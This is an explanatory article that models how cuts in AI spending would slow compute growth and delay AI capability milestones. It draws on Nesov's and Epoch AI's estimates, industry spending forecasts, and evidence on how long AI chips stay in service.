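# How reduced AI investment would delay AI capabilities: models and estimates

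## What connects a cut in AI spending to a later capability date?

Reduced AI investment would delay AI capabilities mainly by slowing the growth of computing power. Researchers measure the delay as the time between the date AI would reach a milestone if investment kept growing and the later date it would reach the same milestone if investment stopped growing or fell. Both dates come from models, most of which share a structure simple enough to work through by hand.

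Investors could force AI companies to cut spending. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They described the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers as a bet on uncertain returns. If the revenue doesn't appear, companies may cut back sharply, and the compute used to train the largest models, which has grown about fivefold a year, would grow much more slowly.

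### From dollars to effective compute

The chain starts with capital spending, the money that companies spend in a year on chips, data centers and their power supply. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the growth of training systems, estimates that OpenAI's Abilene data center would cost $22 billion to $28 billion to build. How much computing the money buys depends on price-performance, which is computing capacity per dollar, adjusted for inflation. By Nesov's figures, 10¹⁵ operations per second cost about $45,000 in the large systems of 2024 and about $22,000 in the generation two years later, an improvement of roughly 1.4x a year.

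Installed compute is the total capacity of the AI chips in service at a given time, and new chips add to it. OpenAI's installed compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2x a year, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Chips work for years after purchase, so a company that halves its orders still has its earlier chips, and its installed compute responds to the cut with a lag.

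Companies then divide the installed compute among three uses. Training compute is the number of operations that go into one model. Nesov puts it at about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which was trained in 2022 on some 24,000 chips. Experiment compute is what a lab uses to test ideas, apart from the final training run. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or inside the lab. In a hypothetical split, a lab might give 10 of every 100 chips to its next big training run, 50 to experiments and 40 to inference. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

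Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a lab reach the same capability with less training compute. Bengio and colleagues cite a central estimate of about 3x a year, with a possible range of 2x to 6x. Their example is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which beats it on a range of benchmarks. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain, which gives the number of operations a lab would have needed for the same result if methods had not improved.

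A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI writes the whole chain as one line of arithmetic:

*money spent on a training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency = effective compute*

Its starting values were $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which multiply to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Nesov's figure for GPT-4. A year of threefold algorithmic progress would raise the effective compute of the same physical run to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The model places the milestone in the first year when effective compute exceeds an estimated requirement.

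Spending can affect that product by paying for the training run and by paying for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Epoch AI's 2023 model includes only the first effect and assumes that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on investment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so the same budget cut delays capabilities far more than in Epoch's model.

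Effective compute is also less precisely defined than its units suggest. Saying that a new method saves two thirds of the compute requires deciding when two models are equally capable, and the answer depends on the test. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines, acknowledges this and adds that a single number for training compute looks increasingly problematic as a measure of what determines capability. The project now displays a benchmark index by default, but its underlying calculations still use effective compute.

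### What "half the growth rate" means

Each quantity in the chain grows by multiplication, so modelers work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a chart where each equal step up the vertical axis is a 10x increase, a quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. The slope for effective compute is the slope for training compute plus the slope for algorithmic progress.

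Halving the growth rate of training compute means halving its slope on a logarithmic scale, so any given increase takes twice as long. Compute that grows 5x a year rises 625-fold in four years. At half that rate, it grows by the square root of 5 each year, about 2.2x, and the same increase takes eight years. By the same reasoning, Nesov describes a fall from 3.55x a year to 1.4x as a slowdown by a factor of nearly four. He projects a 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028, which would take another 22 years to repeat at the slower rate.

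The length of the delay depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If training compute stops growing but algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, effective compute still grows 3x a year, and progress that used to take one year takes about two and a half. If algorithmic progress also falls to half its exponential growth rate, because labs can no longer expand their experiments, effective compute grows only 1.7x a year, and the same progress takes about five years.

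The delay in years then depends on how far away the milestone was when the slowdown began. Even a severe slowdown causes little delay if it starts only a few months before the milestone would otherwise have been reached.

### Three degrees of slowdown

Reduced investment can affect installed compute in three ways. Under flat spending, annual capital spending stays at its last level, but the same money buys more capacity each year, so installed compute keeps growing. Under flat compute, companies replace only the chips that wear out, so installed compute stops growing. In the harshest case, companies buy no new chips, and installed compute shrinks as old ones fail or are retired.

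Take a company that owns 100 units of compute, bought 50 of them last year and loses 5 a year to wear (again, invented figures), with price-performance improving 1.4x a year:

| Scenario | Units bought next year | Installed compute a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 70 | 165 |
| Flat compute | 5 | 100 |
| Purchases stop | 0 | 95 |

The three rows are very different inputs to a forecast, though an investor might describe any of them as the end of the AI boom. Published estimates often disagree because they start from different inputs. Nesov's essay assumes flat spending, with the budget for a single training system no longer rising once it reaches around $140 billion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and simulates only software progress, after AI has taken over AI research. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's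 own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028 but doesn't stop, a milder path than any row of the table.

Forecasters also use different baselines. Epoch AI argues that lead times (the wait between starting a project and deploying its product) grow with project size, by about one year for each tenfold increase in compute. That alone would move a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035, even with no loss of investor confidence. A forecaster who includes this delay in the baseline will estimate a smaller additional delay from a spending cut.

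### The milestones

The milestone with the most data behind it is a time horizon of one month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the working time is that of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a one-month horizon would not show whether AI could do a month of an experienced manager's work.

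Models are quickly approaching the one-month milestone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in this update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is a little over two doublings away, so on this trend models would reach it around the middle of 2027. A year earlier, Whitfill and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach the same milestone, at 50% reliability, in 2029.

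AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition includes a cost limit to exclude systems that could do the work only at extreme expense. In the December 2025 version, the company may use 5% of its compute to run the coders. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, guessed in August 2026 that the milestone corresponds to AI making engineers about 20 times faster, compared with about twice as fast at the time.

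AI research involves choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers all of this work, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the tasks by January 2026 and that the share approaches 100% without reaching it. At 99%, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 1% of tasks, giving each one 100 times the human labor it would otherwise get. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar AI Futures Project milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

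Transformative AI is the broadest of the milestones and the hardest to observe. Epoch AI defines it as AI that would, if widely deployed, bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Because the definition doesn't require that the AI has actually been deployed, a model can count as transformative in a forecast years before any effect shows up in economic statistics.

### Where the method came from

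Forecasts of when AI will arrive based on the computing power it needs predate modern AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s.

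Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" shifted the estimate from the compute needed to run a brain to the compute needed to train one. Cotra also expressed expected algorithmic progress as an equivalent amount of training compute, which introduced effective compute to these forecasts. The report's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) set the compute requirement in the same way and added a feedback loop in which AI automates a growing share of AI research. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than Cotra and Davidson had expected, and updated inputs move the Davidson model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

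Epoch AI's 2023 model was based on a scaling law instead of the brain. A scaling law is an empirical formula that links a model's training compute to how well it predicts text. The developers used it to estimate how much compute would produce a model whose writing a judge could not tell from an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper. The median date was 2029, but the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084, and Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, argued more broadly that compute matters most, perhaps even for progress in algorithms.

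Measurements of AI systems have since replaced comparisons with the brain as the basis for estimating the compute requirement. By late 2025 the AI Futures Project judged that benchmark trends were better evidence about the requirement than any biological comparison, and it set the requirement for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other measures, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers and the revenue of the leading AI company. These methods still use effective compute as the common unit, as Cotra and Davidson did, so they can still estimate how a change in spending would shift the date.

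The newest dates are much earlier. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's February model puts the comparable stage in 2032. If compute stopped growing in January 2027 and algorithmic progress continued at its old rate, the round numbers used above imply that the 2027 date would slip by at most a year and a half, and the 2032 date by eight or nine years.

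## How much does compute growth slow when spending stops growing?

AI companies buy more compute each year partly because they spend more and partly because each dollar buys more. The two growth rates multiply:

*growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance*

If spending rises 2.5x in a year and a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing, that year's purchases provide 3.5x the capacity of the previous year's. If spending stays flat, purchased capacity grows only 1.4x, in line with price-performance. The slowdown is therefore large if most of the earlier growth came from higher spending, as it did at the frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth in training compute since 2010, about 4.1x a year for the most notable models, mainly to larger machines, whose hardware now costs billions of dollars.

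### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compares the systems that labs use to train their largest models. The last row is a projection.

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's system | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | no estimate |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
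| 2028 | Next system on the same trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Capacity grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year. Nesov also gives costs for 2024 to 2026, which rose 2.35x a year while price-performance improved 1.42x a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.3x a year, which matches the elevenfold rise in capacity over those two years. Spending accounts for about 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

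At the same pace, a training system would cost $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the $140 billion system of 2028 borderline plausible and doubts that anyone will pay for the 2030 system unless AI is far more capable by then. If the budget stops rising, compute grows only 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x, which is slower by a factor of a little over 3.7 (log 3.55 / log 1.4). Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of the six years to 2028 would then take 22 years.

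Nesov expects the second 2,000-fold increase in compute to improve capabilities less than the first, because the supply of text will run out. Nesov estimates that the best use of the 2028 system would be to train a model on about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including low-quality text.

One reader estimated growth differently, multiplying growth in the area of silicon that factories produce for AI (1.3x a year) by growth in computing per unit of area (1.2x a year). The product is 1.56x a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. The reader also argued that Nesov's method holds chip designers' profit margins fixed, although margins should shrink once buyers stop raising their budgets. Nesov answered that avoidable margins are at most about 60% of a system's cost. Removing them would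 be a one-time gain of 2.8 years out of 22.5.

That is a minor correction over two decades, but it could be the largest term in the calculation over a three-year freeze. After three years of 1.4x annual growth, a fixed budget buys 2.7 times as much compute. If Nvidia's entire 60% margin also disappeared in that time, the budget would buy almost seven times as much. Nvidia is very unlikely to give up its whole margin that fast, and chip designers with less income might improve their products more slowly. Even so, a short spending freeze could slow compute growth considerably less than the 1.4x rate implies.

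### Checking the figures against 2026 data

Since Nesov wrote in 2025, the hardware has arrived roughly on schedule. Nesov expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, equivalent to 1.0 to 1.25 million H100s. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s in November. It also found that the record for the largest single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, which matches the rate in Nesov's figures for 2024 to 2026.

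Training runs look smaller than the hardware would allow. Nesov calculated that Abilene could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, while the largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's total is 25 times that of GPT-4, which was trained about three years earlier, so the growth rate was about 2.9x a year. Labs publish little about their training runs, so larger ones may exist, but labs may also be using their biggest sites for other work.

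Price-performance has improved slightly faster than Nesov assumed. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that this ratio grew 1.49x a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.36x to 1.66x). At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years, with a range of 15 to 25 years across the confidence interval.

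That estimate covers only chips, not servers, buildings or power. Whole sites may not be getting cheaper as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, more than twice Nesov's estimate for Abilene. One site is weak evidence of a trend, but applying the 1.49x figure to a full construction budget may overstate how much computing the money buys.

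The gains also come in bursts. Adding up the quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists, in constant 2025 dollars, gives chip spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. The growth in each year then splits as follows:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Price-performance | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | 1.6x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

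In 2025 buyers moved to Blackwell chips, and better chips added more to compute growth than extra spending did. If spending had been flat that year, the compute bought would still have nearly doubled. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance improved only 6% a year, so the compute bought would have barely grown if spending had been flat. Nesov's 1.4x is a reasonable average for two decades, but growth during a freeze of two or three years depends heavily on whether a new generation of chips arrives in that time.

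The estimated slowdown also depends on whether a forecaster starts from the compute used in frontier training runs or from sales of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5x a year since 2020. Multiplying that by the 1.49x annual growth in compute per dollar gives 5.2x, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute, so these two factors roughly account for that growth too. Sales of AI chips, measured by their total computing power, have grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

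| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Growth with a flat budget | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training systems (Nesov) | 3.55x | 1.4x | 3.7 |
| Frontier training runs | 5x | 1.49x | 4.0 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3x | 1.49x | 3.0 |
| All AI chips sold | 2.5x | 1.49x | 2.3 |

Training runs grew faster than chip sales because a lab can enlarge its biggest run without buying more chips, either by using more of the chips it already has or by training for longer. It can keep doing this for a while after its capital spending stops growing. The fourfold slowdown therefore applies to a lab that freezes the budget of the training run itself, and the 2.3 figure is better for the industry as a whole.

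### Lead times slow growth even when investors are willing

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI begin their 2025 lead-time argument with the observation that investors prefer to commit money in stages, because nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment in compute would earn. Investors pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting product is on sale, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next tenfold increase. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

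Each stage lasts at least as long as its lead time, and bigger projects run into slower constraints:

| What the lab must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
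| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho use these estimates to add a year for each tenfold increase, which moves the trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The delay accumulates to five years even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from the $15 billion that OpenAI's compute was worth in 2025. At 2.2x a year, OpenAI needs a little over five annual steps to reach a trillion, each about a third of a tenfold increase. If each step can begin only when the previous one has finished, the first takes four months longer than a year, the second eight months longer, and so on up to twenty months longer for the fifth, which adds about five years in total.

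The result depends heavily on the one-year figure, which Edelman and Ho don't use consistently. Near the end of the essay, they give the increase as eight months per tenfold and say it could be four. The arithmetic above would then give a delay of about three and a half years at eight months, or less than two years at four.

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes a year or two. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. A government that treated AI as an emergency could pay to shorten schedules further, and automation might eventually speed up construction. Investors might also learn to predict revenue from benchmarks, so they wouldn't have to wait for a product launch. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though they admit they have little evidence on how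 much time extra spending can save.

The evidence since then is mixed. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, both well above the 2.2x in the original argument. But part of that growth comes from renting data centers that other companies had already built, which involves much less waiting.

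The construction pipeline fits the argument better. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list of planned sites, the capacity of the largest data center rises from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. That is 2.2x a year, compared with 3.3x over the previous two years. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company that wanted to beat Hyperion by January 2028 would need to have started already or to build as fast as xAI did.

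### What forecasters expect companies to spend

Spending is growing quickly in 2026, and several forecasters expect it to level off by 2028. In July, the bank UBS forecast that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, would rise 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Those rates imply about $840 billion in 2027 and $890 billion in 2028. Nesov's trend requires $770 billion for one training system in 2030, which is more than UBS expected all the hyperscalers together to spend in 2026.

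TrendForce, a market research firm, was much more optimistic in October. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Some of the dollar gap between this forecast and UBS's exists because TrendForce covers a wider group of companies, but TrendForce also expects spending to grow by at least 57% in 2027, while UBS expects 25%. Forecasts of this kind have been too low before. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service, found that analysts raised their 2027 estimates for the 14 largest public data center developers by 56% in the six months to February 2026.

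More recent revisions have been downward. In December 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds' capital spending through 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026). Neoclouds are specialist firms, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. It expects the combined spending of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow about 40% in 2027 and 7% to 9% in 2028.

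The analysts blamed financing and permits, and demand for AI computing still looks strong. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity through 2027 and that prices for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. But some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded around 18%, according to *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026), and the company sold $3 billion of new shares instead of borrowing at that rate.

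Hyperscalers can borrow much more cheaply, but they too are running out of their own money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of the five largest would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, further growth in spending depends on lenders and shareholders, who can withdraw their support before a data center is finished.

### From a spending forecast to a compute growth rate

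Multiplying the forecast growth in spending by the growth in price-performance gives the growth in the compute that spending buys. The spending forecasts are not adjusted for inflation, so the price-performance figure should not be either. Epoch AI estimates that unadjusted price-performance grows 1.45x a year. UBS forecasts that spending will grow 1.25x in 2027, which implies that compute will grow about 1.8x (1.25 × 1.45).

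| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, hyperscalers | 2.6x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, hyperscalers and neoclouds | no figure | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| TrendForce, nine cloud companies | 3.0x | at least 2.3x | no figure |

These growth rates are for the compute that companies buy each year, and growth in installed compute follows with a lag. The UBS result for 2026 is close to the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI measured in chip sales, which suggests the method is about right for the whole industry.

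By 2028, the UBS forecast is close to flat spending, because compute purchases grow 1.5x that year, barely more than they would from price-performance improvements alone. Over 2027 and 2028 together, purchases would grow 2.8x, compared with 6.25x if the trend of 2.5x per year continued. In 2028 the industry would buy less than half as much compute as it would on trend, which would put it about eleven months behind.

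The conversion assumes that chips remain a constant share of capital spending and that their prices follow the same trend as from 2023 to 2025. Both assumptions could be wrong. EconoTimes notes that rising component costs account for part of the growth in TrendForce's figures, and paying more for the same memory adds no computing power. A pause between chip generations would slow compute growth more. If price-performance improved only 6% a year, as it did from 2023 to mid-2024, compute purchases under the UBS forecast would grow just 1.5x over the two years combined. Such a pause looks unlikely for 2027, because Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and the data behind Epoch AI's 2.5x did not yet include any Rubin sales.

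## How long could the chips already installed sustain progress?

The lag between a spending cut and its full effect on installed compute follows from one equation:

*installed compute next year = installed compute this year − chips that fail or retire + spending × price-performance*

Spending affects only the last term. How much the existing chips soften the effect of a spending cut depends on how large a year's purchases are compared with the total installed, and on how quickly old chips go out of use.

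### Working through the three scenarios

Suppose spending has doubled every year while price-performance improved 1.4x a year. Purchases of compute have then grown 2.8x a year, and so has installed compute. A company that now has 100 units had 36 a year ago and bought the other 64 since, if no chips have retired. If its spending now goes flat, the same budget buys 1.4 times as much each year:

| Year | Units bought | Installed compute | Growth | Installed compute if spending keeps doubling |
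|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 100 | 2.8x | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 190 | 1.9x | 280 |
| 2 | 126 | 316 | 1.66x | 784 |
| 3 | 176 | 492 | 1.56x | 2,195 |

Installed compute grows 4.9x in three years, compared with 22x if the boom continues. Growth falls gradually toward 1.4x a year because the purchases made at the end of the boom were so large. In Nesov's calculation, growth drops to 1.4x a year immediately, because Nesov considers the largest new system that a fixed budget can buy and doesn't count the earlier chips that a company keeps.

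Holding compute flat implies a very large cut in chip spending. If 9% of chips fail each year, a company with 100 units needs to buy only about 9 in the first year to replace them. Its old budget would have bought more than 90, so its spending has fallen by about nine tenths. A model that holds compute constant from some date therefore describes a near-collapse in chip purchases, or a legal limit on them. The effect would be much milder if investors only refused to raise budgets.

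If purchases stop altogether, the result depends on how long chips last. The next table starts from the same boom and sets installed compute at 100 when the slowdown begins. The last column shows the result of flat spending for the same assumed chip lifetime.

| How chips drop out | Purchases stop: after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Flat spending: after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
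| All retire at six years old | 100 | 99 | 96 | 489 |
| 9% fail each year | 91 | 83 | 75 | 459 |
| All retire at three years old | 91 | 67 | 0 | 411 |

Under flat spending, cutting the chips' lifetime from six years to three lowers total compute by only a sixth, because most of the compute is new. If purchases stop for three years, almost all of the compute remains with a six-year lifetime, but none remains with a three-year lifetime.

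### How much compute is installed

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents using their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take a quarter or two to start operating after they are sold. Most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

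In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. If that rate holds through 2026, cumulative sales will reach about 52 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. The sales trend implies a similar total of 53 million, because sales were about 13 million in 2025 and growth of 2.5x would bring them to 33 million in 2026. If installation takes one quarter, roughly 42 million would be running at the end of the year.

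From that starting point, three years of flat spending with price-performance improving 1.4x a year would bring the total to about 260 million by the end of 2029, before retirements. With Epoch AI's measured rate of 1.49x, it would be about 290 million. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, the total would be around 870 million. With flat spending, the industry would have five times as much compute as in 2026 but less than a third of the trend total.

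Very little of this compute is old. Epoch AI's shipment records include about 1.6 million H100 equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023, although they leave out some chip designers in those years. That is 3% of the estimated total for the end of 2026, and buyers now receive about that much every two weeks. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, but the totals are growing so fast that this makes little difference.

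Chip lifespan would matter a great deal in a long freeze on purchases. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely, so the huge number of chips bought in 2025 and 2026 would wear out or be retired between 2028 and 2032. If companies stopped buying chips for three years starting in January 2027, those losses would begin during the freeze.

### How fast chips fail

The claim that AI chips survive only one to three years rests on weak evidence. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives that range and cites an unnamed Google architect who put the maximum at three years under normal AI workloads. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the remark to a social media post by an anonymous investor. The investor seems to have taken it from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews,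 which gives the insiders a reason to sound certain. Goedecke also points out that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have quoted it.

Records from actual machines suggest longer lives:

| Chips | What happened | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster for training Llama 3 | Failures during the training run | about 9% |
| Titan supercomputer, best-cooled positions | Over 90% survived six years | under 2% |
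| Titan, warmer positions in the same bottom racks | Over 60% survived six years | up to 8% |
| A university cluster | Under 20% failed in six years | under 4% |

The Meta figure comes from *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, and Goedecke collected the others. The university figure comes from an anonymous comment on a web forum. Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, is better documented, but its chips drew less power than today's and ran different workloads. Meta's cluster is the closest match to current use. Its 9% figure may overstate permanent losses, since technicians can repair some failed chips.

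Large operators report long service too. Google has said it runs eight-year-old chips at full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020. Companies have reasons to make such statements, and Amazon might have replaced failed A100s with spares, but the statements are still hard to reconcile with a maximum lifespan of three years.

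New chips can be less reliable at first. *GPU Useful Life*, a collection of research notes, cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that 15% of Blackwell chips had to go back to Nvidia, and treats these as early defects that testing can catch. In a freeze, the newest chips would be the most likely to have such defects, and their owners would depend on Nvidia's warranty for replacements.

For a three-year freeze, losing 2% to 9% of chips each year seems more plausible than losing every chip as soon as it is three years old. At those rates, with no purchases at all, 75% to 94% of the chips would still work at the end of the freeze.

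### When a working chip stops being worth running

Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about accounting. Many large operators spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon lengthened the period for its servers from three years to four in January 2020. Longer periods raise reported profits, so these periods are poor evidence of how long the hardware works.

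Critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that the chips will lose their value sooner than their owners assume in their accounts. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives Nvidia's reply that older chips find buyers who use them for inference and other work. The dispute is about whether resale prices will be high enough to justify the accounts. The first owner of a chip that resells for a tenth of its original price takes a large loss, but the chip still computes as fast as before for its next owner. Investors could therefore lose most of their money in a wave of bankruptcies while installed compute stayed almost unchanged.

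Older chips are earning more in 2026 than many people expected. The increases of 30% to 50% that Thoelcke reported at CoreWeave were for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, which include the A100 and H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some through 2028. CoreWeave has rented out A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

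Posted rental prices show weaker demand for the oldest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks the median hourly price for three age groups of chips. From October 2024 to November 2026, the price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 through 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. These trends are approximate because the mix of providers and chip models changes from month to month. Even the oldest group rents for far more than its electricity costs.

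An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an A100 up to 400, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 11 cents an hour for an H100 and 6 cents for an A100. If an H100 rents for $1.60 an hour, that price could fall by more than 90% and still cover the electricity. Staff, repairs and building rent would raise the break-even price, but rental prices would still have to collapse before owners could save money by switching off chips from 2023 or later.

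A shortage of power gives owners a different reason to retire chips. According to the figures Goedecke uses, Nvidia's B100 needs twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work, or 2.5 times as much per watt. An owner who can't get more power may scrap A100s that are still profitable to free up power for newer chips. Oak Ridge shut down Titan for much the same reason, though most of its chips still worked.

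If companies stop buying chips, this reason for retiring old ones disappears, because no newer chips would need the power. Retirement ages from the boom years are a poor guide to how long chips would stay in use during a freeze. Owners would probably run their chips until they broke, provided customers still wanted the compute. High rents in 2026 don't guarantee that demand would last, since they reflect a shortage. If lenders withdrew while AI revenue held up, the shortage would get worse and old chips would become more valuable. If customers left as well, rents would fall, and some chips might sit idle while still counting as installed.

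### Chips and buildings already on the way

Installed compute would also keep growing for a while after companies stopped making new commitments. The most certain growth would come from chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on. At the end of 2025, switching them all on would have raised running compute by 25% to 67%, depending on whether the usual delay before chips are switched on was one quarter or two. Later in 2025, CoreWeave's delay fell to weeks, from about three months in May, so the stock of unused chips may be shrinking relative to the total.

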